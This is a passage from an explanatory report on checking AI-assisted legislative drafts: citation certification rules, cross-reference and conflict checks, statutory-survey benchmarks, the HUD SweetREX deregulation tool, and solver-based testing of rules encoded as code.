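The best argument for a special rule is that it makes the signer ask whether AI was used and, if so, who checked the result. Castel found no evidence that LoDuca had asked Schwartz anything about the affidavit with the fake decisions. An order like Starr's would have required LoDuca to ask both questions. But he had already sworn that a document was true without checking it, so he might have signed another form the same way. A court rule also applies to people who represent themselves. They are not bound by professional ethics rules and account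 for most of the known US cases.

Opponents reply that such rules duplicate existing ones. Paykin lists six provisions under which New York courts can already punish a lawyer for a brief like the one in *Mata*. New York's advisory committee on AI argued that anyone who signs a paper promises that nothing in it is fictitious, and preferred relying on that promise to a ban or a disclosure rule, according to Bloomberg Law's *NY Court System Proposes Permissive AI Policy for Attorneys* (2026).

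Disclosure rules also have to define AI, which is difficult. A New York bill, A.8546, would require a separate affidavit with any filing drafted with the help of generative AI. Paykin shows that the bill's definition is broad enough to cover grammar checkers, scanning software and citators. Requiring an affidavit for using a citator would discourage lawyers from using one, which would make errors more likely. The bill also sets no penalty for omitting the affidavit. Florida's approach seems better because the promise itself never mentions AI, which avoids the problem of defining it.

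None of this shows that any rule reduces errors, and there seems to be no study that measures it. The problem grew after the Fifth Circuit rejected a special rule, but known cases were increasing worldwide, including in places with special rules. Counting sanctions would not show whether a rule works either, because a new rule may lead judges to look harder, which would raise the count even if lawyers were making fewer errors.

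Florida's rule change could help show whether local court orders prevent false citations. Before 15 June 2026, some of the state's circuits required disclosure and certification and others did not. Since then, all have had the same statewide rule. Researchers could draw random filings from both groups of circuits, from before and after that date, and check every citation. Suppose the share of false citations rose from 4% to 6% in the circuits that lost their local orders and fell from 5% to 4% in the others. The statewide rule and any improvement in AI models should affect both groups about equally, so the three-percentage-point difference between the two changes would be an estimate of what the local orders had been preventing. The estimate could be off because the circuits that adopted orders may have differed from the rest to begin with.

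### Who does this job for a bill

Avianca's lawyers checked the citations because their client stood to win if the cases were fake. A bill may have no such opponent. The opposition party can check a contested bill, but Porto Alegre's councillors all wanted free water meters and had no reason to look for faults. Proposed regulations are more likely to be checked, since companies with money at stake read them and send in comments. Even in court, having an opponent doesn't guarantee that someone will check. *Judge kicks lawyers off cases are finding out both were using AI* (Amir, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a judge removed lawyers from a case after finding that both sides had used AI.

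A bill also has no signatory who can be punished for its errors. It names a sponsor, but the US Constitution protects members of Congress from lawsuits over their legislative acts, and a sponsor who cites a nonexistent statute risks little more than embarrassment. *Did AI write that speech?* (Fanning, 2026) describes a New York proposal that would require lawmakers to disclose when they have used AI, but disclosure does not ensure that anyone checks the citations.

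A council could create both roles in its own rules of procedure. The sponsor would sign a promise like Florida's, and the clerk would not schedule a vote without it. The council would also assign someone, perhaps a lawyer working for the minority party, to try to prove the promise false. The sponsor of the sample ordinance would have had a good reason to open the State Water Services Act before signing. If he had signed without looking, the person assigned to check could have found within minutes that the Act has no article 61.

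## Checking a draft against itself and against the law in force

A draft whose citations are all real can still contradict itself or the law in force. A program can do most of the internal checks, because they require only the text of the draft. Checking against existing law is much harder, because a conflicting provision could be anywhere in a code of millions of words, and whoever finds it then has to decide which provision prevails.

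### Defined terms

A defined term is a word to which the text itself gives a fixed meaning, like "meter" in the sample ordinance. The check has five steps:

1. List every term the draft defines, and the provisions each definition covers.
2. Find every place where the draft uses each term.
3. Flag terms that the draft defines and never uses.
4. Flag words that look like defined terms, usually because of a capital letter, but have no definition.
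5. Read each use with the definition in place of the term, and see whether the sentence still makes sense.

A program can do all but the last step. In the sample ordinance, it would flag "Department", which appears three times with a capital letter but is never defined. That may be harmless, since a city's code often defines its departments in one place for all its ordinances, but someone has to check whether this city's code does.

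The last step catches words used in two senses. If the council added that a meter must stand within two meters of the street, the definition in section 1 would make both words mean water meters. That would mislead nobody, but the same mistake with a word like "employee" can do real harm. A drafter might define "employee" to include contractors for a section on workplace safety and use it twenty sections later in a rule on pensions, which would then cover contractors too.

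Definitions also have a scope. Section 41.4 of San Francisco's Administrative Code defines certain terms "for purposes of this Chapter 41". Surani, Gailmard and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Is the Law?* that a program that cuts the code into passages and reads each one alone will miss those definitions when it reads the rest of the chapter. A program that ignores the limit to Chapter 41 will wrongly apply them to every other chapter.

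### Cross-references

A program can check cross-references by treating each provision as a point and each cross-reference as an arrow from one point to another. It can then look for arrows whose target is missing, either because it never existed or because the draft deletes it. It can also look for loops. If section 8 applies "despite section 12" and section 12 applies "despite section 8", each overrides the other and there is no way to tell which one prevails.

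An arrow can also lead to a real provision of the wrong kind. To find these, the program needs to know what each provision contains and what each arrow expects to find at its target. For the sample ordinance, the labels look like this:

| Section | Contains | Points to | Expects to find there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Definition | – | – |
| 2 | Duty, deadline | – | – |
| 3 | Relief from charges | Section 4 | A deadline |
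| 4 | Exception | Section 2 | A rule that can have exceptions |
| 5 | Source of power | Article 61 of the Act | A power to make ordinances |

Section 3 refers to "the deadline in section 4", but section 4 contains no deadline. The only deadline in the ordinance is the 30 days in section 2, so the program can also suggest changing the reference to section 2. A simpler program that checks only whether the cited section exists would miss this error, because there is a section 4.

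Read literally, section 3 never helps anyone, because the Department can't miss a deadline that doesn't exist, so the customer goes on paying. A court might well read "section 4" as "section 2", but correcting the number before the vote is much cheaper than a lawsuit.

A program can recognise some deadlines by looking for the word "within" followed by a number of days. That pattern would miss "no later than the end of the month", and it's unclear whether "promptly" should count as a deadline. A language model can label a wider range of wording, but it will mislabel some of it. A drafting office could measure how often by taking a few hundred acts with correct cross-references, changing one cross-reference in each to point to the neighbouring section, and counting how many of the changes the model finds and how many correct cross-references it flags.

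The same labels allow a check for missing parts. A program with a list of the parts that every proposed federal rule needs would have immediately flagged the Gemini draft in ProPublica's report, which seemed to lack the rule itself.

### Legal text in a format that programs can read

In an ordinary document file, "section 4" is just a string of characters, and a program has to guess that it is a cross-reference. Legislatures increasingly publish laws in XML, a format that puts a label around each part of a text. In simplified form, section 3 might begin like this:

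```
<section id="s3">
  <num>3</num>
  <content>If the Department misses the deadline in
    <ref href="#s4">section 4</ref>, ...
  </content>
</section>
```

The "ref" label marks a cross-reference, and its "href" gives the target. The US Congress uses a labelling format called United States Legislative Markup (USLM). Akoma Ntoso, an international format that began as a United Nations project for African parliaments, does much the same job elsewhere. The US Government Publishing Office (GPO, 2018) dates the XML edition of the US Code to 2013. According to a report by the Office of the Clerk of the House, GPO also leads the work of putting other legislative documents into USLM.

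The labels matter because legal codes are deeply nested. Surani and colleagues mention a section of US immigration law with eight levels of subdivisions. A phrase at the bottom level may be a fragment of a sentence that starts several levels up. For the US Code, their program could follow the XML labels, but for other codes it had to recognise headings and numbers by their patterns. It probably has to do the same for many city codes, and it will sometimes get the structure wrong.

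A language model can write its draft in XML from the start, so no one has to add the labels afterwards. But the model may label a reference as pointing to section 2 when the visible text reads "section 4". A checker should compare the two, because readers see the text but programs follow the label.

### Amending instructions

Most bills change existing law. They do this through amending instructions, provisions that say which words to strike, insert or replace. A reviewer has to carry out each one on the current text:

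1. Get the official text as it will stand when the amendment takes effect.
2. Find the words to strike, and count how often they appear.
3. Make the change.
4. Read the whole provision as amended.
5. Check the defined terms and cross-references again, including those in other provisions that point to this one.

Suppose an amending act contains the instruction "In article 12, strike 'thirty days' and insert 'sixty days'." If article 12 says "30 days", the instruction fails because the words to strike are not there. If "thirty days" appears twice, once for complaints and once for appeals, the instruction doesn't specify which period changes. It can also fail because another act has already changed the words. A language model that relies on an old version of the law will write instructions for that version, and the error won't be apparent until someone tries to carry them out.

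Such mistakes get through Congress. When the Office of the Law Revision Counsel, which maintains the US Code, can't find the words an act strikes, it adds a note that the amendment "could not be executed". In the example above, the editors would note that "thirty days" does not appear in article 12. They can't correct the act itself, but if Congress's meaning is obvious, they sometimes make the change in the Code anyway and explain that it reflects the "probable intent of Congress".

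A punctuation error can cause a law that is still in force to be left out of the statute books. In 1916 Congress allowed national banks in towns of up to 5,000 people to sell insurance. Misplaced quotation marks seemed to put this provision inside a section of an older law, and in 1918 Congress replaced that section with a new text that didn't mention insurance. From 1952 the US Code omitted the provision as repealed. The Supreme Court held in 1993 that the quotation marks were a mistake and that the provision had been in force all along.

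The US House has software for this check, the Comparative Print Suite, which helps it meet a House rule calling for documents that show how a bill would change current law. The Office of the Clerk's *Comparative Print Suite* (2024) reports that all House staff have had access since October 2022. Anyone can compare two versions of a bill, but staff must take a course before using the tool that compares a bill with current law. The Office's *Comparative Print Suite* (2025) reports that 60 Senate staff were also testing the suite in November 2025.

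A comparative print makes an omission easier to see, but someone still has to ask the reason for it. For the 2017 tax act, a print would have shown that the act struck the categories of building improvements from the list of property with a 15-year deduction period and put nothing in their place.

It is hard to find out how often the suite itself makes mistakes. The Office of the Clerk's *Comparative Print Project* (2022) says that feedback on the suite's accuracy was "positive and helpful", but this is weak evidence because a wrongly applied amendment can produce text that looks fine to users. The suite also depends on its data. Burke testified that his office was helping to convert the US Code files so that the suite would keep working after the change to a new version of USLM.

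In the UK, bills are drafted with software called Lawmaker. Its *Auto-application of amendments* lists the kinds of amendment to a bill that the software can't apply automatically, including any that move or divide a provision. Users have to make those changes by hand, and an office can use the list to plan for that work.

### Does the draft fit existing law?

The most important external check is whether the enabling law permits the draft. Doubt about this is one of the grounds on which the UK's Joint Committee on Statutory Instruments can report a regulation. A reviewer finds the provision that grants the power and notes who may use it, on what subjects, and under what conditions, such as a duty to consult someone first. The reviewer then compares each section of the draft with that provision. One power rarely covers everything in a draft. For example, a power to install and replace meters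 may not include a power to set water charges.

The next check is for contradictions. Two provisions contradict each other if in some situation nobody could obey both, or if one forbids what the other allows. Many apparent contradictions disappear once the reviewer reads the definitions and exceptions. For those that remain, lawyers use three general rules: a higher law prevails over a lower one, a later law over an earlier one, and a specific law over a general one.

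The rule that a later law prevails over an earlier one can conflict with the rule that a specific law prevails over a general one. Suppose a 2010 statute exempts hospitals from late fees on water bills, and a new bill imposes a late fee on "all unpaid utility bills". The bill is later, but the exemption is more specific. Courts usually try to give effect to both laws and are reluctant to conclude that the new one repealed the old one without mentioning it, so they would probably keep the exemption. If the sponsors want hospitals to pay the fee, the bill should name the 2010 statute and expressly repeal the exemption.

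Duplication can lead to conflict later. Two provisions that require the same annual report cause no trouble until the legislature amends one and forgets the other. The Library of Congress has been working with House staff to test a program that finds bills with similar text. The program should catch copying, but it may miss bills that impose the same duty in quite different words.

All three checks need a complete search, because a single missed provision can defeat the draft. The US Code has about 33 million words, or 33,000 passages of 1,000 words. Comparing each section of a five-section draft with each passage takes 165,000 comparisons. If a model wrongly flags one harmless pair in a thousand, the reviewer gets about 165 false alarms. Comparing pairs would also miss contradictions that appear only when three provisions are read together, such as a rule, an exception and a distant definition.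 It is more practical to collect every provision on the draft's subject first, then look for conflicts among those.

### How well AI surveys a whole code

Lawyers call a collection like this a statutory survey, and people are not very good at making one. In 1982 the US Department of Justice tried to count the federal crimes, and after two years its lawyers had only a rough guess of 3,000. Surani and colleagues, at Stanford, built the Statutory Research Assistant (STARA) to do such surveys with a language model. STARA splits a code into passages of about 1,000 words and adds to each passage its headings, the definitions that apply to it and the start of any sentence it continues. A keyword filter then selects several thousand candidate passages. A model labels each candidate as relevant or not and generates an explanation.

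Precision is the share of a survey's results that are relevant, and recall is the share of all relevant provisions that the survey found. For federal crimes, STARA found 99.8% of the provisions on the best existing list and added 514 more. The researchers estimated its precision at 98% by checking a random sample of 50 results. In similar tests on reports that Congress requires from agencies and on San Francisco's city commissions, recall was at least 99.5% in both.

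These recall figures are probably somewhat too high. The researchers could only measure recall against provisions that people had already found, often with keyword searches. STARA also filters by keyword, so it could miss the same unusually worded crimes that those searches missed, and these misses would not lower its measured recall. The researchers acknowledge this possibility.

A later, harder test used the US Department of Labor's published comparison of state unemployment insurance laws, which takes a team of federal lawyers more than six months a year to produce. In *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) turned the comparison into 1,647 yes-or-no questions about whether a particular state has a particular rule. They put the questions to STARA and to survey tools from the two main commercial legal databases.

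| System | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering yes every time | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Westlaw AI | 58% | 50% | 91% |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 69% | 29% |
| STARA | 83% | 76% | 87% |
| STARA, corrected | 92% | 94% | 89% |

The last row is there because the official answers were incomplete. STARA returned 181 rules that the government's lawyers had not listed, and the researchers confirmed that 135 of them were real. The researchers, some of whom had helped to build STARA, corrected only its score, partly because Westlaw's tool had returned 596 unlisted rules and checking them all would have taken too long. On three questions, however, they checked the unlisted rules from all three systems. Of these, 7 of STARA's 9 were real, compared with 3 of 8 from Lexis and 5 of 47 from Westlaw, so correcting every score would probably not raise Westlaw's tool to STARA's level.

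For a reviewer looking for conflicts, recall matters most. Suppose ten provisions bear on a draft and the system finds each with a probability of 0.89, independently of the others. It then finds all ten with probability

$$0.89^{10} \approx 0.31$$

Two of the 40 types of question produced 24 of STARA's 69 misses. One asked whether people may look for part-time work while they receive benefits. States word such rules in so many ways that the keyword filter sometimes removed the relevant passage before it reached the model. In other cases, the rule was in a regulation, and STARA had searched only statutes.

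This suggests that turning the filter off would be an easy improvement for short codes. STARA's users can do this, but it takes more computing time. With the filter on, STARA took about three hours to answer one question for all fifty states. A city checking one ordinance against its own code and a few state acts has far less text to read, so it can have the model read all of it.

The errors of interpretation would matter just as much in a search for conflicts. STARA sometimes treated expired rules as current, such as a benefits formula still in Michigan's code that applies only to claims from before October 2000. A reviewer who relied on this reading would report a conflict with an expired rule. STARA also read a Michigan provision on sharing information about food stamps as a power to deduct food-stamp debts from unemployment benefits. A reviewer who relied on a similar misreading of an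 enabling law would approve a rule that the agency had no power to make.

Lexis's tool also changed its answers to 12 of 24 questions when the researchers asked about three states at a time instead of all fifty. Reviewers can check for this by asking the same question in two ways. Consistency is weak evidence that answers are correct, though, since Westlaw's tool answered yes to all 24 questions both ways, and seven of those answers were wrong.

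These tests measure how well a system finds provisions on a known subject, but not whether it notices that two of them conflict. A drafting office could test that with ordinances that courts have struck down for contradicting state law. It would give a model each ordinance along with the state's code and count how often the model finds the conflict. Repeating the test with ordinances that courts upheld would give a count of false alarms. The rulings should be recent, because a model may remember older ones.

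San Francisco used a survey of its laws to find reporting duties it could drop. One city department had asked the City Attorney's Office which of the department's reporting duties were outdated or duplicated. The office was already working with the Stanford team, and it widened the question to every reporting duty in the city government, according to Apolitical. STARA searched about 16 million words of city law and listed the duties it found. Stanford RegLab (2025) writes that many of them had been on the books for decades and served little purpose, and that the city attorney then led a consultation on them. People, rather than the model, decided which duties should go.

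### The deregulation tool at the US housing department

In 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a unit the Trump administration had set up to cut government, built an AI tool to find federal regulations to delete. According to DOGE slides described in TechSpot's *DOGE's AI tool misreads law*, the tool would examine about 200,000 regulations, of which about 100,000 could be deleted. The test case was the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), where the tool was called SweetREX after DOGE associate Christopher Sweet. It was introduced in the slides as an "AI solution for regulation extermination".

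The instructions for staff later became public. HUD's *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool* (2026) shows a spreadsheet with a row for each section of the department's regulations. The tool gave each section a YES or NO under the heading "Statutorily Required", with an explanation. A NO meant the section should be deleted. Staff then chose AGREE, DISAGREE or EXCLUDE, using EXCLUDE for sections that needed some other procedure. For sections that stayed, they reviewed individual clauses the tool had proposed removing. The tool then drafted the official documents for the deletions, and lawyers edited them.

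A regulation can be lawful even if no statute requires it, because statutes often say that an agency "may" make the rules it considers necessary. A yes-or-no finding on whether a statute *requires* a regulation is therefore the wrong test of whether the regulation is lawful. The instructions confused being required with being authorized when they described sections marked NO as lacking "a statutory basis". An administration is free to drop lawful rules it dislikes, but it should give its policy reasons and not suggest that the law left it no choice.

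The tool's nine criteria mixed law and policy in the same way. DOGE said it had derived them from an executive order and from *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, a 2024 decision in which the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes. One criterion was whether the regulation had a clear basis in the best reading of its statute, which is a legal question. Others were whether its costs appeared to outweigh its benefits and whether it held back innovation. Nobody can answer those questions by reading a statute, and a statute made up most of the model's input.

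Even the legal search was incomplete. For each section, the tool fetched only the statutes that the official online edition of the regulations cites as authority. If the section's real basis was in a statute that the citation left out, the model couldn't see it and might have reported that no basis existed. A valid rule could then be deleted because the agency's list of authorities was incomplete.

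The process also favoured deletion. Staff read that "the proposed regulatory eliminations are the default case". Anyone who wanted to keep a section against the tool's advice had to write about three or four sentences of reasons, while deleting one against its advice took a single sentence. The difference is small for one section, but TechSpot reports that HUD used the tool to make decisions on 1,083 sections in under two weeks, or more than 100 every working day. At that pace, having to write a few extra sentences gives staff a real reason to click AGREE.

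Deleting a section also breaks the definitions and cross-references that depend on it. The guide gave two examples. If a section that defines the Director's role is deleted, staff should change "Director" to "Secretary" elsewhere, and if section 110.8 is deleted, they should remove the words "as detailed in section 110.8" from other provisions. But staff had to find such places and type in the corrections themselves. A program could have listed every provision that referred to a deleted section.

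Staff found that the tool sometimes wrongly concluded that a regulation's drafters had misunderstood the law. The Jackpot's *DOGE Builds AI Tool to Cut 50 Percent of Federal Regulations* reprints a Washington Post report in which a HUD employee described a couple of places where the tool had found that a rule went beyond its statute, but "the AI read the language wrong". HUD's spokesperson said the tool was not meant to replace staff's judgement, according to The Daily Beast.

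One employee's account of a couple of errors doesn't show how often the tool was wrong. HUD could have made a rough estimate by counting how often staff chose DISAGREE in its spreadsheets. That count would miss any wrong findings that busy staff let through. It would also include some cases where staff disagreed because a rule was useful, which the instructions allowed, and not because the tool had misread the law. For a better estimate, HUD could have had lawyers assess 100 randomly chosen sections without seeing the tool's answers.

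FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled 'regulation extermination' tool to HUD* reports that the released documents don't show whether HUD wrote or rescinded any rules based on the tool's recommendations, and that HUD's public inventory of AI uses doesn't list the tool. HUD did not answer FedScoop's questions. DOGE has since closed as an official office and passed much of its work to the Office of Personnel Management, according to HousingWire's *DOGE may be dead, but its deregulatory housing agenda lives on*.

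The public can't check the prompt either. DOGE's slides list the nine criteria and mention more than 8,000 words of instructions to the model. But HUD withheld over 100 documents about how it used AI to pick regulations. Harper, of the Freedom of the Press Foundation, reports that HUD claimed that AI prompts are part of its confidential deliberations, apparently without any legal precedent. This matters because a prompt that told the model to look for reasons to delete would explain many of the NOs.

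### The waiver and article 30

The State Water Services Act is short, so it is easy to search all of it for conflicts with the sample ordinance. Anyone who has read the Act to find a power over meters will already have seen article 30, which lets only the state regulator waive water charges. Under section 3 of the ordinance, a customer "owes no water charges" until the Department replaces the meter, which amounts to a waiver by the city and so conflicts with article 30.

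A keyword search could easily have missed this, because the ordinance never uses the word "waive". A lawyer has to work out the legal consequences. The city might argue that section 3 is compensation for poor service, not a waiver, but that argument looks weak because the customer doesn't pay for water they used. If it fails, the state act prevails over the ordinance and section 3 has no effect. The council could ask the regulator to approve the waiver, or give customers some other remedy for a late replacement, but it would need to find a legal power for that too.

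The two faults in section 3 also affect each other. While the cross-reference pointed to section 4, the waiver could never apply, so it never conflicted with article 30 in practice. Changing the cross-reference to section 2 lets the waiver apply, which creates the conflict. A reviewer who checked for conflicts first and then corrected the cross-reference could have completed both checks and still sent the council an unlawful provision. The reviewer therefore has to repeat the earlier checks after any correction, however small.

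## Translating rules into code and running test cases

Once section 3 of the sample ordinance points to the right deadline, someone still has to work out how much a customer saves when the Department is late. An encoding is a legal rule translated into a program or logical formula, which a computer can run to do this calculation for any set of facts. Encodings suit rules that work like arithmetic, such as taxes, benefits and deadlines. Governments that publish official encodings of their rules call this "rules as code". People can also search an encoding for tax-avoidance schemes or use it to check a chatbot's answers.

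### Searching for gaps and contradictions

In an encoding, each rule has a condition and a result. Let $X$ contain every set of facts the law could apply to, and let rule $i$ give the result $v_i(x)$ when its condition $c_i(x)$ is true. A sound encoding gives exactly one result for every set of facts:

$$\forall x \in X:\quad \bigl|\{\, v_i(x) : c_i(x) \text{ is true} \,\}\bigr| = 1$$

If a case meets no rule's condition, the law has a gap. If two rules apply to the same case and give different results, the law contradicts itself. A general rule applies only where none of its exceptions do, so the encoder has to write those exceptions into the rule's condition.

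A solver is a program that looks for values satisfying a list of conditions. The reviewer uses it to look for a counterexample, meaning facts that fit no rule or fit two rules with different results. If the solver shows that none exists, the formula holds for every set of facts, including those nobody thought to test.

Goutagny, Fromherz and Monat (2024), in *CUTECat*, illustrate the search with a simplified income tax. The general rate is 20%. Households that earn no more than $10,000 pay 10%, and households with three or more children pay 15%. Their tool, CUTECat, runs the encoded tax on one household and records which conditions were true or false along the way. It then reverses one of them, has the solver find a household to match, and repeats this until it has tried every possible combination. Here it needs four households:

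| Income | Children | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 0 | 10% |
| $0 | 3 | 10% and 15%, a contradiction |
| $10,000.01 | 2 | 20% |
| $10,000.01 | 3 | 15% |

Four households are enough because each represents all the others that meet the same conditions. Each of the tax's three sentences is clear on its own, so a reviewer could easily miss that two of them conflict for a poor family with three children. Someone with legal authority, not the solver, has to choose between 10% and 15%.

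### Catala and the French benefits

CUTECat works on programs written in Catala, a language for statutes that Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko designed and described in *Catala* (2021). Laws usually state a general rule first and add exceptions later, sometimes many pages later, while most programming languages require all the cases to be in one place. In Catala, the code for each paragraph sits directly below the text of that paragraph. The general rule is a default, and a later provision marked "exception" overrides it when the exception's conditions hold. If two provisions apply and neither is marked as overriding the other, the program stops with an error.

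A programmer writes the code with a lawyer alongside. The first example was section 121 of the US tax code, which exempts up to $250,000 of the profit from selling a home if the seller owned it and lived in it for two of the previous five years. To encode that one sentence of the law, the programmer and lawyer had to settle how many days "two years" means and whether the years of owning the home and living in it must overlap. The work is slow. Four two-hour sessions covered about 15% of the section, though that included the hardest part.

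Merigoux and colleagues used this method and found an error in the official online simulator for France's family benefits. They encoded the rules and compared their results with the simulator's for some test households. The results matched, but when they then read the simulator's source code, they discovered that it applied an income cap to single-child families in overseas territories, whom the law exempts. Their test households had evidently not included a family affected by the error.

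CUTECat finds such families systematically. It generated 186,390 test cases in under seven hours when run on the encoding of France's rental housing benefits. It found one contradiction, which Merigoux had already found by hand. One rule covers people who share a flat, another covers people who rent a single bedroom, and both apply to people who share a bedroom with roommates. The authorities thought the case unlikely to arise and never said which rule prevails.

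Goutagny and colleagues also planted 20 faults in the housing program, and CUTECat found them all. They made the faults by deleting exceptions, duplicating them or reversing conditions, but kept only changes that created a gap or a contradiction. A program that applies 15% where the law sets 10% still gives exactly one result, so this search would miss the error.

People can miss such errors too. Merigoux and colleagues showed 18 law students Catala code for section 121 in which they had deliberately replaced "at most" with "at least". After a short lesson, seven students said they could certify that the code matched the law, but only two of those seven had spotted the error. The researchers found this encouraging for people who had never programmed, but it also suggests that a lawyer's signature on an encoding doesn't guarantee that it is correct.

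### Asking a model for the answer

Since encoding takes so long, an office might prefer to give a language model the statute and the facts and ask for the result. Researchers need questions with known answers to measure how well this works, and encodings can supply those answers. *A Dataset for Statutory Reasoning in Tax Law Entailment and Question Answering* (2020) used tax provisions translated into code by hand for this purpose, but people also had to write every case.

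*OpenExempt* (Servantez, Lawsky and colleagues, 2026) also automated the test cases. People who go bankrupt in the United States can claim exemptions that protect some of their property from creditors, such as a car up to a certain value. Exemptions differ between states, and which state's law applies depends on where the person lived in the 730 days before filing. Experts encoded the federal rules and those of five states, and a program generated 9,765 questions and computed the answers. The questions range in difficulty from identifying which laws apply to finding the combination of exemptions that protects the most property.

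The researchers tested 13 models and scored them from 0 to 1 on a measure that combines precision and recall. On the hardest kind of question, GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.93 to 0.94 on simple cases, but 0.40 to 0.52 on cases with more property, more moves between states and more state laws. No model scored above 0.63 on any kind of question in the advanced set.

Models built for step-by-step reasoning were almost perfect at picking the right state's law for people who had lived in one place, and only slightly worse for people who had lived in two. For people who had lived in four, the score of every one of these models fell by at least 0.145. Irrelevant facts, such as a temporary stay in another state, barely affected the strongest models on the easier questions but substantially lowered their scores when they had to find the best combination. An official who tries a model on a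 few simple cases will therefore get a misleading idea of how it handles complicated ones.

These models are from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones would probably do better, but *Law And Order* (2026) found a similar weakness in GPT-6. By the strictest measure, the model got 38% of tax returns right when it worked directly from the instructions, and 100% with an encoding of the tax rules.

### Asking a model for the encoding

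The remaining option is to have the model write the encoding. Digital Government Hub's *AI-Powered Rules as Code* reports four experiments that Georgetown University's Beeck Center ran on rules for food aid and health insurance in seven US states. The 2024 models could help turn policy into code, but they needed the official documents and human review wherever the logic was complex. When researchers asked chatbots who was eligible for a program, the answers averaged 4.5 out of 5 for relevance but 2.0 for completeness. If an encoding leaves out a condition in the same way, it will approve people whom the law excludes.

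Models soon learned to write code that runs. GPT-4.1 produced valid Catala code for French tax law 88.8% of the time, according to *Closing the Loop* (2026). *Legal Requirements Translation from Law* (2025) had GPT-4o turn 13 state laws on data breaches into Python, and nearly all of the code compiled. A program can compile and still get the law wrong, so these rates don't measure legal accuracy.

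The 100% reported in *Law And Order* is a better measure because it concerns the tax returns themselves. GPT-5.5 got only 17.5% of returns right when it had to translate the forms in a single pass. The method that reached 100% ran the program, located its errors and had the model repair them. Bae (2026) points out in *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* that this method found the errors by comparing the program's results with those of OpenTaxSolver, a free tax program. No such program exists for a new bill.

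### When the encoding is consistent but wrong

A solver proves things about the encoding and not about the law. If the encoder misreads a provision, the solver will check the misreading.

Bae measured how much this can matter, using South Korea's rules on which companies count as small or medium-sized. The rules changed in 2015, and a transitional provision let some companies keep their old status until the end of March 2018. Bae encoded the rules and had language models do the same. When Gemini 3.8 Flash received exactly the right provisions, its encodings agreed with Bae's in 98.9% of cases, so the model would have looked nearly perfect if this had been the only test. But its encodings agreed with the companies' self-reported status in only 89.0% of cases.

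The companies' reports are also an imperfect standard, because companies make mistakes and Bae's encoding left out the rules on ownership, which seem to explain about a third of the disagreements. The reports did help with an ambiguity in the transitional provision, though. Companies covered by the provision do not get the usual three-year grace period after outgrowing the limits, but the text does not specify whether they lose it for good or only until March 2018. A solver would not detect a problem with either reading, because each gives every company exactly one status. The two readings gave different results in 189 cases, and the reports matched the permanent-loss reading in 130 of them. This shows how companies applied the provision, although a court could still disagree.

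Nobody has reported anything yet under a draft law, so the reviewer needs other evidence that the encoding matches the text. There are three practical ways to get it.

### Comparing two encodings

If two people encode the same provision separately, a solver can look for facts on which their programs give different results. Each difference means that one encoder made a mistake or that the text allows two readings.

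In *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, Vernie and Grabmair (2026) used nine language models to translate ten provisions of EU law into code. Of the 304 pairs of encodings similar enough in structure to compare, about half gave different results for at least one set of facts. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the nine models, also turned selected differences into short stories that a lawyer could judge. In one, a company sells police a system that infers people's race from their faces. Four encodings of the EU's AI Act prohibited the system and four allowed it. They differed on whether an exception covers all police use or only the use of lawfully acquired data. The European Commission and civil-society groups also interpret the exception differently. A drafter who saw such a difference before lawmakers voted could fix the wording.

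Comparing two encodings can't reveal an error they share. Two of the models disagreed about a gym contract under EU rules on unfair terms, but both had also misread the same provision in another way, which comparing them would not have shown. Language models often make the same mistakes, as in the Colombian test, so it would be safer to have a person write one of the encodings.

The encoders also shouldn't discuss the text too much beforehand. Bae cites work by Witt and colleagues, in which legally trained people encoded Australia's Copyright Act differently unless they had first agreed on key terms. Agreeing first makes the programs match, but it can also hide an ambiguity that the exercise was supposed to find. The encoders do need a common list of inputs, such as the date of the report and the date of replacement, so that the solver can compare their programs, but they should settle everything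 else separately.

### Test cases written by lawyers

A lawyer can instead use the text of the law to work out the correct result for some invented facts, without seeing the encoding, and then compare it with the program's result.

France's tax authority keeps a private set of these cases. Its tax program was written in an old in-house language, and *A Modern Compiler for the French Tax Code* describes a modern replacement that researchers built for the software that runs it. Bae reports that the replacement passed all 476 usable cases for 2018. That is good evidence that it works in the situations the lawyers chose, but the French officials Merigoux and colleagues interviewed said that tight budgets limit the number and quality of the cases lawyers write.

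A solver can choose the situations more thoroughly, but it doesn't provide the legally correct results. At five minutes each, checking the 186,390 housing cases by hand would take more than 15,000 hours. A sensible compromise is to have the solver produce cases for every exception and threshold, and have a lawyer work out the correct results for a few dozen of them. The lawyer should include cases just below, at and just above each threshold, because a reversed comparison or a mistaken "less than" changes the result there.

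If a language model writes the encoding, the office should make sure the model cannot access the lawyer's results. Bae had to discard a first round of tests because the names of grading files appeared in 33 of 78 logs. Bae then reran the models in separate folders.

### Changing one fact at a time

A reviewer who doesn't know the correct result often still knows which way it should move when one fact changes. For example, if a family's rent goes up and nothing else changes, its housing benefit should not go down. Programmers call checking for this metamorphic testing. A program can run these checks on thousands of random cases because nobody has to work out the correct answer for each one.

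*Technical Challenges in Maintaining Tax Prep Software with Large Language Models* (2025) describes how such tests showed that OpenTaxSolver, an open-source tax program, had not been updated correctly after the law changed. *Law And Order* later used the same program as the standard for repairs. In *An LLM Agentic Approach for Legal-Critical Software* (2025), the tests also made tax software written by models more accurate.

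The tests miss any error that leaves the direction unchanged. For example, a benefit that is 10% too low for everyone still rises with rent. The expected direction is also an interpretation of the law and may be wrong. Some benefits stop completely when income passes a limit, so a family that earns slightly more ends up with less money overall. A failed test may therefore reflect what the legislature intended, and the reviewer has to reread the law.

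### Thirty or ninety

Suppose the state regulator has approved the waiver in section 3 of the sample ordinance, so that it no longer conflicts with article 30. A customer reports a theft on day 0, the Department replaces the meter on day 45, and water costs 2 a day. Let $d$ be the day of replacement and $s$ the day on which the waiver starts. The waiver is then worth

$$W(d) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } d \le 30 \\ 2\,(d - s) & \text{if } d > 30 \end{cases}$$

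The encoder can't finish this program without a value for $s$, and the ordinance doesn't give one. It says only that the customer "owes no water charges until the meter is replaced". If the waiver starts when the deadline passes, $s$ is 30 and the customer saves 30. If it goes back to the day of the report, $s$ is 0 and the customer saves 90.

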